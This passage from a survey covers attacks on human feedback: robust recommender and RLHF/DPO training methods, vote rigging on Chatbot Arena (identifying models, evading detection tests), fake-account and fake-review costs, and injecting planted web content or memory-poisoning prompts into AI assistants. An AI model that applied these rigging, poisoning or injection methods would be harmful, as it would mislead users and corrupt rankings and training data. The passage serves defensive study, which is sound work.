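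A nearest-neighbour method may never recover in this way. The attacker can copy an honest profile and add false ratings for products that the honest user left blank. The copies then match Ana as well as the originals do, no matter how many films she rates. In Yan and Van Roy's example, where half the profiles are fake, the distortion stays the same however many products the user rates.

Yan and Van Roy also tested the methods on Netflix ratings of 500 films, adding fake profiles that promoted half of the films. Distortion stayed below the bound for the two sturdier methods but far exceeded it for the nearest-neighbour method. Neither of the sturdier methods was as accurate as Netflix's own system, but Yan and Van Roy had not tuned them for accuracy.

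The bound covers average distortion across products, and Yan and Van Roy warn that it gives no guarantee for any particular product. With 10% fake profiles, an attacker who concentrated on one film could shift its predicted rating by almost a full star out of five without exceeding the bound, which would be enough for a seller who wants to promote one product.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that guarantees how many of a user's top recommendations would survive any attack by a given number of fake users. The method trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and recommends the items that the most recommenders choose. If 1% of accounts are fake, a random group of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, while a group of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The method computes the guarantee from how many recommenders chose each item. The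 guarantee is for attacks that make recommendations worse in general. If it protects seven of ten recommendations, an attacker may still get a chosen product into one of the other three places.

### The evidence that assistants lack

The influence limiter, DSybil and Christiano's protocol all determine which users to trust by comparing their ratings with a later verdict on the same item. A film stays the same for everyone, so Ana's rating of it can be used to check earlier ratings. An assistant writes a new answer each time, and usually only one person sees it. To test one user's vote against another's, a provider would have to show the same answer to several people or treat similar answers as one item.

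Even then, the later verdict may be wrong. A film recommendation is meant to please Ana, so it was bad by definition if she dislikes the film. But if she gives a thumbs-up to a false claim about the Federal Reserve, that shows only that she believes it, and the fake account that promoted the claim would then gain reputation. Christiano's protocol can average out random errors in the feedback, but not a false belief that many users share.

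Assistants also receive few votes per person. The Google developers in the first section rated about 0.6% of the responses they received. At that rate, an honest user would see more than 3,000 responses before casting the 19 votes that the simple limiter requires in the best case. A fake account can vote on every response, so the rule would delay honest users more than attackers. Some honest people rate much more often than average, and a provider could rely on them, as DSybil does. But it would need to keep a lasting identifier for each of them, and Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it.

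A provider could pay trusted reviewers to check a random sample of votes and base reputations on the results. If they checked 1% of votes, a user would cast about 1,900 votes before the reviewers had checked 19 of them. An automated judge would be cheaper, but in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests an AI judge often rejected useful corrections, so honest users would lose reputation for reporting errors that the judge could not detect. Reputations are more practical where a program can check the answer, as in coding, although an attacker might earn reputation on easy coding questions and then use it when voting on claims that nobody checks.

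Jia and colleagues' method doesn't need a later verdict. A provider could apply the same idea by training many reward models on separate groups of accounts and taking the median score. This would work best for common topics. If most votes about a little-known software library came from fake accounts, most of the reward models that had learned anything about the library would have learned it from the attacker.

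### Preference tuning that does not reward lying

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider raters who lie to get a model that suits them better. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. None of the existing methods they examined is strategyproof, and in one of them a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

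Making a training method strategyproof can make the resulting model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best model would give. With 1,000 raters, that is a thousandth. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which implies that a voting rule immune to lying must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either way, almost everybody is unhappy in some cases. The result covers only the worst case and doesn't estimate the usual loss.

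To avoid this result, they also assume that the model can adjust each feature of its answers, such as length or formality, independently of the others. Their method then estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median. If five raters value detail at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the last one claims 500 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 102 while the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates.

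If each of the $k$ raters judges $n$ pairs of answers and there are $d$ features, a rater can gain at most about $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\kappa$ is smaller when the rater's pairs cover the possible answers well. The resulting model falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k}+\kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the pairs cover the answers of the best model. The second term shrinks only if $n$ grows faster than $k^2$. For 1,000 raters and a $\kappa^*$ of about 1, the bound becomes useful only when each rater has judged well over a million pairs. The method may do better than its bound, but the theory offers little reassurance to a service whose users each cast a handful of votes.

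The theory also treats every account as a person whose preferences deserve equal weight, so an attacker still benefits from having more accounts even when strategyproof training removes the benefit of lying about preferences. For example, an attacker with 600 of 1,000 accounts can control the median by reporting the same malicious preference from each, without exaggerating it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite a method by Hao and Duan that is closer to the influence limiter. Raters give feedback in sequence, and the system gradually gives more weight to those who prove accurate, though it still needs a way to check their accuracy.

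### Training methods that tolerate false labels

A provider could also accept that some votes are false and change the loss function so that they do less harm. Most earlier work on such losses assumed random mistakes. If each label is wrong with a known probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a standard correction replaces the loss $\ell$ on a pair with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

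where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected answers. On average, the result equals the loss on the correct label. An attacker's votes break the assumption because they are concentrated. If 1% of all votes are false but 90% of those on one topic are, a correction for 1% noise hardly affects that topic.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from 2026, deals with labels that an attacker chooses to flip. In the log-linear models from the previous section, flipping a label has a larger effect the more the two answers differ, so the developer can calculate before training which flips would do the most damage. The Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the greatest potential effect, without checking whether anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

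Let $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the potential effects in descending order, $N$ the number of pairs and $\delta=s_{(K+1)}$ the largest effect among the pairs that remain. If the attacker flips at most $K$ labels, the training gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term accounts for the honest data that trimming discards, and the second for the damage from flipped labels that remain. If all pairs have the same potential effect $s$ and $K$ is small, the bound is about $3Ks/N$, compared with $Ks/N$ for ordinary DPO, so trimming makes the guarantee worse. Trimming improves the guarantee only when a few pairs have much more influence than the rest.

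The experiments fit this analysis. In the main test, the attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 preference pairs taken from Reddit. Each model was scored on how far its choices among candidate answers departed from those of a model trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, the score was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for Trim-K.

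The gain was much smaller against an attack aimed at a specific change in the model. Trim-K combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model scored 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. In tests on three datasets, the combined methods beat ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

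The guarantee fails if the developer sets $K$ below the true number of flips, and setting it too high wastes honest data. The proofs cover only log-linear models, though the paper also reports preliminary tests on small models of another kind.

Trimming could also miss attacks like the one on code in *LLM Hypnosis*. Two programs that differ only in whether they check a security certificate have almost the same text. If the model's features mainly reflected that text, Trim-K would give the pair a low score and keep it in the training data.

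## Vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards fall between recommender systems and AI assistants. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to a public ranking. A high ranking is good publicity. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Google's chief scientist cited one to declare a new model a success.

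Like users of an assistant, Arena's voters judge text written by a language model. But their votes change only one rating per model, much as star ratings change a film's score, so researchers can calculate what fake votes would do. Researchers can also test attacks on real data, because the operator has published about 1.7 million votes.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating $\xi$ and assumes that chatbot $A$ beats chatbot $B$ with probability

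$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}=\sigma(\xi_A-\xi_B)$$

The operator finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, then rescales them. On the published scale, a chatbot rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles. Reward models use the same formula, with a score for each response in place of a rating for each chatbot.

### Recognising a model and voting for it

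An attacker who wants to promote one chatbot must first recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to find out how hard that is (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). Asking "Who are you?" often identifies the model, but Arena discards votes on answers that mention a model's name.

A more discreet attacker can prepare prompts in advance. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models, then trained a simple classifier to identify the target model's answers by the words they contained. With the best types of prompt, such as maths problems or questions in Spanish, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Even guessing from the length of an answer alone was more accurate than chance. According to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*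 (2025), image leaderboards have the same weakness.

Models are harder to identify without prepared prompts. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tried to identify them from answers to ordinary users' prompts. When they picked the answers most likely to come from a given model, they were right more than 80% of the time for most open models but only about 40–50% for OpenAI's, compared with 25% for random guessing.

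Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 1,670,250 real votes, assuming a classifier with 95% accuracy. The attacker enters a prompt, then votes only if the target seems to be one of the two models. The table lists these votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker enters.

| Model and change of rank | Honest votes on record | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
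| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Their results show this for six of the eight one-place moves within the top five, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. The 696 votes that put Gemini first are 0.04% of all votes on the site but 3.5% of Gemini's own, and the share of the model's own votes matters more, as an item's share does on a recommender.

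The attacker needs so many interactions because the target appears in only about 1.6% of battles when pairs are drawn at random from 129 models. The target's rarity also makes the 95% accuracy less impressive, since that figure comes from a test in which half the answers were the target's. On the site, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the other battles would raise about three false alarms for every correct identification. Votes based on these false alarms would mostly be spread across other models and do the attack little harm, but they would give the operator more suspicious votes to find. The reported vote counts seem to exclude these votes, because the counts match how often the target appears.

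New models are easier to promote because the site shows them more often. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the live site in October 2024, two models that were released two days later each produced 10% of the answers. Each battle shows two answers, so a model with that share appears in about a fifth of battles, and casting 700 votes for it would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000.

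### What the attack costs

Suppose an attack takes $N$ actions, and an account can perform at most $m$ of them before the site blocks it. The attacker then needs $N/m$ accounts, rounded up, at a price of $c_{\text{account}}$ each. Every action may also cost something, such as a fee for solving a CAPTCHA, and the attacker must build the classifier once. Huang and colleagues add these up to get the total cost:

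$$c=\lceil N/m\rceil\,c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the classifier is the only significant expense. Fifty answers of 512 tokens cost at most $0.128 from a proprietary model and $0.046 from an open one. For ten proprietary and twenty open models, the total is about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. This estimate does not apply to the real site, which has always had some defences.

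Defences raise the other two costs, which are accounts and classifier training. If each account could perform only 100 actions, the attacker would need 450 accounts to move Gemini from second place to first, and the total cost would depend mainly on the market price of accounts. The operator could also reject repeated prompts. If the attacker then had to train a new classifier for each prompt, 45,000 interactions would cost $99,000.

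That last estimate is probably too high. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it identified the correct one for about 79% of answers to prompts not in its training data. A company that wants to promote its own model may not need a classifier, because it can hide a watermark in the model's answers or check answers against its logs.

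### Why copying the ranking defeats a simple test

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to identify dishonest accounts. In the first, the operator uses past data to estimate how likely an honest user would be to cast each of an account's votes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then computes

$$T(x)=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid\text{honest})$$

A high $T$ means the votes are unusual. The operator simulates many honest accounts and flags the real account if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones score at least as high.

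In a simplified version of the test, an account is flagged if at least 42 of its 100 votes are upsets, meaning votes for the lower-ranked model. Suppose honest users prefer the higher-ranked model in 70% of battles, so about 30 of their 100 votes are upsets. An attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent produces about 50 upsets and is flagged. An attacker who instead votes for the higher-ranked model in those battles produces only two or three, because the target rarely appears. This attacker passes because the test checks only for unlikely votes, and these votes are more predictable than an honest user's.

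The operator could also flag accounts whose votes include too few upsets. But the published ratings show how often each upset should happen, so an attacker could include upsets at that rate.

For the second test, the operator adds random noise to the ratings it publishes. Anyone who copies them will then vote in a slightly wrong way, and the operator can compute the ratio

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{noisy ratings})}{P(x\mid\text{true ratings})}$$

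A high ratio suggests that the account copied the published ranking. If attackers copy it, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test catches more of them at the same rate of false alarms. In the experiments, adding more noise helped catch more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. An attacker who had saved an earlier, accurate ranking could use it to evade the test when voting on the models it lists.

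Both tests rely on many people voting on the same few models, which lets the operator learn what normal votes look like. An assistant's provider has no such baseline, because nearly every vote is on a new answer.

### Votes on unrelated models

The attacker in these simulations wastes about 98% of interactions on battles without the target. Min and colleagues showed how to use them. The fitted Bradley-Terry ratings make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number:

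$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(\xi_i-\xi_j)=w_i$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between models $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is the number of wins for model $i$, with ties counting as half.

For every battle, Min and colleagues' attacker works out which vote would most improve the target's position relative to the model just above it. Suppose that rival has won many battles against a third model. If the attacker votes against the third model in its battles with models other than the rival, the third model's rating falls. The formula then predicts more wins for the rival over the third model than the rival actually had, so the rival's rating falls too. The target rises past the rival if the target has faced the third model less often.

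With 20,000 interactions added to the 1.7 million real votes, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only on the target. It still raised the target by five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the strategy's gain by about one place at most.

In these tests, the attacker knew which models were in each battle. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to rely on the classifier. The average gain was about five places for an attacker with the full voting record and about three for one who saw only the public ratings.

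Defences had limited effect. The likelihood test caught the attacker who had the full voting record, but when that attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the gain shrank by less than 15%. The version based on public ratings was hard to detect even without added normal votes. Min and colleagues also tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The attack still moved its target up six or seven places, and such a filter would also discard honest votes for the underdog.

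### Rigging with honest votes

In a study of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found a simpler rule that also uses battles without the target model. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. With up to 10,000 votes, this rule raised models by up to 15 places, while the slower method of calculating the best vote each time raised them by up to 20. However, the simple rule makes almost every vote an upset, so the first test above should catch it quickly.

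Attackers can also manipulate the ranking without casting a dishonest vote. In strategic prompting, they choose prompts that suit the model they want to promote, then vote for whichever answer is better. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th place when Fleisig and colleagues added battles in Hungarian. Tests for dishonest votes cannot catch this because the votes are honest. The leaderboard's operator could notice a surge of Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content worked almost as well.

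In strategic nomination, a model provider tries to raise one model's rank by entering copies of another model, which the first usually beats and its competitors beat less often. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Arena's *Our response* says that providers may test several variants of their models before release. This might let a provider try the attack, but ten copies of one model would be easy to notice.

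Fleisig and colleagues' largest gain, 45 places, came from combining copies with chosen prompts. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places this way. The method used no false votes, so the gain is weak evidence of what a group of fake voters could achieve.

In their experiments, manipulating 10% of the votes also produced about the same gain whether the dataset was a quarter or twice its original size, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, because the same ratings still fit best if every honest and fake vote is counted twice. Unlike unrelated examples in a chatbot's training data, nearly every honest vote on a leaderboard helps determine the ratings that the attacker wants to change. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five million votes, about three times as many as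 in the simulations by Huang and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, so their attacks would probably need more votes today.

Even on a large site, a model with a narrow lead remains vulnerable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest on Chatbot Arena and on similar sites for images, web design and search. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proposes calculating how many forged or flipped votes a claim about two models can withstand. Readers could then see which leads a small group might have faked.

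### Evidence from the live site

All of these changes in rank were simulated. In this research, Zhao and colleagues came closest to a real attack when they used a program to get past the live site's bot checks and submit votes. They submitted only tie votes, to avoid distorting the ranking. Their test shows that the checks could be bypassed on a small scale in 2024, but it doesn't show whether the operator later removed the votes.

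The leaderboard's operator said in a January 2025 note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. At the time, it was adding logins and another CAPTCHA system to its existing bot protection and limits on use. Someone later claimed in an online forum to have rigged votes and made more than $10,000 by betting on the ranking. In its reply, the operator emphasised its defences and did not confirm the attack. Outsiders would need the site's internal records to tell whether the votes counted.

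Bets on leaderboard rankings give people outside the AI companies a reason to rig votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a bet on Polymarket, a betting site, on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in the threat, but it acknowledges that the published simulations do not show what an attack would cost against today's defences.

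### Leaderboard votes as training data

Developers also train models on data from these sites. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have used votes from open platforms to train and evaluate reward models. In a separate experiment, adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's fine-tuning raised its win rate on a related benchmark. The Decoder reported that Arena showed Google's and OpenAI's models more often than others, which gave those companies more user data.

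Rigged votes could therefore affect models as well as rankings. A reward model trained on votes that always favoured one chatbot might learn to prefer that chatbot's style. An attacker could also try to teach it to prefer a certain slant on a topic by asking about that topic and voting for answers with that slant.

In a public dataset of 100,000 votes, 500 rigged votes would make up 0.5%. That share was enough for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor in a reward model, though their annotator had more harmful answers to choose from. Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on rigged leaderboard votes to see what it would learn.

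## What an attack costs and what it can earn

An attack that works in a simulation may still not be worth anyone's while. Someone who attacks for money has to expect to gain more than they spend, after allowing for the chance of failure and for the provider removing the effect. As a formula, the condition is

$$s\,v\,T > C + d\,L$$

where $s$ is the chance that the attack works, $v$ the gain per day while it works, and $T$ the number of days before the effect fades or the provider removes it. $C$ is the cost of accounts, actions and preparation, as in the cost formula for leaderboards. The provider catches the attacker with probability $d$, and the attacker then loses something worth $L$, such as a shop's reputation.

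Suppose an attack costs $200, has a 10% chance of working and would earn $50 a day if it worked, and the attacker has nothing else to lose. The effect must last more than 40 days for the attack to make a profit on average. With an 80% chance of success, it would break even in five days.

### What a fake account costs

Many platforms verify new accounts by texting a code to the user's phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell the use of numbers that can receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). Its makers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate prices from four of those at a time. They weight the averages by available stock.

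The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

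Some of these phone numbers don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. If buyers pay for failures too, a 26-cent verification costs about 29 cents per working account at a 90% success rate and $1.24 at 21%.

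Prices for AI services are harder to find. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms covered but gives only a typical price across all platforms, about 50 cents. An OpenAI price might not help much. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people no longer need a phone number to open a ChatGPT account, only to create their first key for the API, the service that software developers use. OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default, so a poisoner has little use for such a key.

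When an AI company asks for a phone number, passing the check may not cost an attacker much. Castle, a bot-detection company, reports in *How bots and fraudsters exploit free tiers in AI SaaS* that it found verification messages from Claude, OpenAI, Mistral and Poe on temporary phone numbers that anyone can use.

### What sellers pay and gain on Taobao

On Taobao, a huge Chinese marketplace, a shop earns one reputation point for each completed sale with a good rating. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five websites where Taobao sellers hire people to place fake orders. Over two months in 2014, they recorded 219,165 fake-order tasks from more than 11,000 sellers.

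The hired worker searches for the product, often browses a few other shops or pretends to chat with the seller, and then pays. The seller ships nothing or an empty package, but enters a tracking number bought from the website. After a few days the worker confirms delivery and leaves a perfect rating, and the money for the goods goes back to whoever supplied it. The average fee was $0.28 to $0.38, depending on the website, and a tracking number cost $0.40 to $0.70, so a fake sale of a physical product cost the seller roughly a dollar or less. Workers could buy more Taobao accounts for $0.20 to $0.50 each.

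Xu and colleagues compared clothing shops that bought fake orders with ordinary clothing shops of the same age. In four weeks, the top quarter of the cheating shops gained at least 50 to 82 reputation points, depending on their age, while the top quarter of ordinary shops gained at least 5 to 8. From this, they concluded that cheating shops could build a reputation ten times faster. But some of those points came from the fake orders, and they did not measure how many honest customers followed.

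Cheating sellers risked little. Xu and colleagues could identify the shops of 4,109 of them, and Taobao penalised 89 (2.2%) by closing the shop or resetting its reputation to zero. If the penalty cost a seller $5,000, the expected loss $dL$ was about $110.

One website also sold reputation in bulk, charging $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001. Xu and colleagues tracked 12 shops that bought this service, and each got its points within a day. Their reputations then stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, which suggests that the points didn't quickly attract customers. Taobao reset the reputations of two of the 12 shops to zero within ten days. That is a much higher rate than for ordinary fake orders, but the sample is tiny.

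### What a fake review earns on Amazon

A fake review on Amazon costs far more, because the reviewer normally buys the product to get a "Verified Purchase" label on the review. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups. The reviewer pays the full price, posts a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra cash, $6.24 on average.

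The seller gets most of the refund back, because Amazon passes on the price of the order minus its commission. What the seller loses is the cost of making the product, plus tax and fees. Let $P$ be the price, $\lambda$ the share of it left after production costs, $\tau$ the sales tax rate, $F$ PayPal's fee and $c$ Amazon's commission. Without a cash payment, one review costs $P(1-\lambda+\tau+F+c)$, and each honest sale earns $P(\lambda-c)$. The review pays for itself if it brings in at least

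$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda+\tau+F+c}{\lambda-c}$$

honest sales. He and colleagues put the tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8% for many products. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs about $19 and an honest sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales. If the same product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. One extra sale is enough when the margin $\lambda$ is about 63%, which He and colleagues consider realistic for many cheap imports. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

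After sellers began recruiting reviewers, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 and stayed higher for several weeks, but declined once recruiting stopped. The share of one-star reviews then increased. But the products kept a better position in Amazon's search results for at least two months.

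Many of the sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during these campaigns, which could explain the extra sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used Amazon's unusually large purge of reviews in March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time and got little or no increase in reviews. The sales rank of these products worsened by about 22%, while the rank of the other products improved by about 16%. This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales.

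It is less certain that the fake reviews were profitable. The four extra units sold each week include the reviewers' own purchases, and new reviews had risen from about six a week to roughly twelve, so these averages don't show that sales to other customers covered the cost. But the Facebook groups carried around 13,000 requests for reviews a day, though some may have been duplicates, and sellers would probably have stopped posting them if the reviews usually lost money.

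Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but on average it did so more than 100 days after they appeared. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. Deletions this late reduce $T$ very little for a seller who wants a few weeks of higher sales.

### Pricing an attack on an assistant

In the earlier example, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to supply 1% of a million feedback items, or 25 accounts if 250 items are enough. The table shows what those accounts would cost at several of the average prices from the Cambridge data. None of these prices is for accounts on an AI assistant, so the table gives only a rough range.

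| Price per account | 25 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK average) | $2.50 | $100 |
| $0.26 (US average) | $6.50 | $260 |
| $1.24 (US average, if 21% of attempts succeed) | $31 | $1,240 |
| $4.93 (Japanese average) | $123 | $4,930 |

Supplying 1% of 100 million items would take 100,000 accounts, which would cost $26,000 at the average US price. A large company or a government could afford that, though it is too much to spend on a prank.

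A verification price covers only signing up. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals". An attacker may also have to connect from many internet addresses, make each account look like a real person's, and keep it open long enough for the provider to use its votes.

The attacker also needs people or a program to cast the votes. At the rate measured for GPT-5 in *LLM Hypnosis*, an attacker would need about 580 prompts to upvote 250 false answers, and about 23,000 to upvote 10,000. At 33 cents per prompt, the middle of the Taobao fee range, the labour would cost about $190 for the small attack and $7,700 for the large one. Both figures are probably too high, because a prompt should take less time than a Taobao task, which takes about five minutes, and a program could type the prompts. Still, they suggest that prompting and voting may cost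 more than the accounts.

Preparation is the hardest cost to estimate. The attacker has to find a request that works and may want to test it on an open model first, but can't learn from those tests how the provider selects and filters its feedback.

Voting on an assistant's answers also requires no purchase, unlike posting a fake review on Amazon, so the cost per vote stays low however many votes the attacker casts. This difference matters even more for attacks on competitors. He and colleagues point out that a seller must pay a rival's full price to post a fake one-star review of its product, so such attacks rarely make sense. With an assistant, downvoting an answer that mentions the rival costs no more than upvoting one that doesn't.

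Anyone who can open accounts in bulk can also make money from them in other ways. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes underground services that resell access to AI models. One of them pools accounts that come with free credit, such as $100 from Amazon's cloud service, and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price. If the service could sell all the credit on 1,000 such accounts, it would quickly take in $5,000 to $15,000. To choose poisoning feedback instead, an attacker would need to expect to earn at least as much from it.

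### When the attacker finds out

A seller who buys fake orders or reviews can see whether they work. Reputation scores and search positions are public, and the seller has a record of every sale. If nothing has changed after a week, the seller can stop paying or try another method.

Someone who poisons an assistant's feedback gets no such signal. A provider with the right to train on a vote might still discard it or use it months later. Training on the vote might not visibly change the model's answers. If a new version gives the desired answer more often, the attacker can't easily tell whether the votes caused it, because the provider will have changed many other things too.

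These uncertainties multiply. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed: the votes pass the provider's filters, the provider trains on them, the training changes answers to ordinary questions, and the change survives later training. The attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. If it costs $200, a success must be worth more than $3,200 for the attacker to profit on average, so a low price alone does not make an attack attractive.

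Despite these doubts, an attack could be worthwhile. A software company might risk $200 for a 6% chance of becoming an assistant's default suggestion. An attack that needs thousands of votes would be much less attractive.

Frequent retraining helps the attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $200 and has a 5% chance of success. The attacker then needs 20 attempts on average, for a total of $4,000. If the provider releases a new model every three months, 20 attempts take five years. If it retrains every day, they take under three weeks, and the attacker can adjust the votes after each attempt. Cursor's five-hour cycle is closer to the daily case. With a cycle this short, an attacker could also stop voting for a few days and see whether the effect fades.

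However, the attacker can't learn from frequent retraining whether a filter discarded the votes. Frequent retraining may also shorten $T$, because later honest feedback can undo the change sooner and the provider can correct a bad update within hours.

### Cheaper ways to influence an assistant

A business can influence what assistants recommend without changing how they are trained. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and anyone can write on some of the pages they find. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and combine the results into a report. It found that different questions on the same topic often led the agents to the same Reddit threads and videos. An attacker could therefore add a comment to one of these pages and reach many users without knowing exactly what they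 would ask.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open-source agents without posting anything online. For each topic, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to one page's snippet. One snippet recommended a Mexican restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the added words | Reports that named the invented product or business |
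|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% |

When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, and the attacker added about 130 words to up to three threads per topic, 18% to 31% of the agents' reports mentioned the fake product or service. The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. The agents readily recommended a fake roadside assistance service but were warier of a fake cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, they never retrieved the page the attacker had chosen.

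All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well behind the best, and newer models may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without posting false information on the real web, so they counted how often two of them cited pages that users can write on. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those by OpenAI's Deep Research, so the opportunity for attack differs widely between products. The experiments also assume that moderators leave the comment in place until a search engine indexes it.

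Even so, this route is much cheaper than feedback poisoning. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or about five cents each. The attacker can check the result by asking the assistant, without waiting for a new model. After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this there, and some forums changed their moderation in response.

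Other companies target the memory feature that lets an assistant retain facts about a user between conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft examined links in emails for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses. Some of the tools for making the buttons are free.

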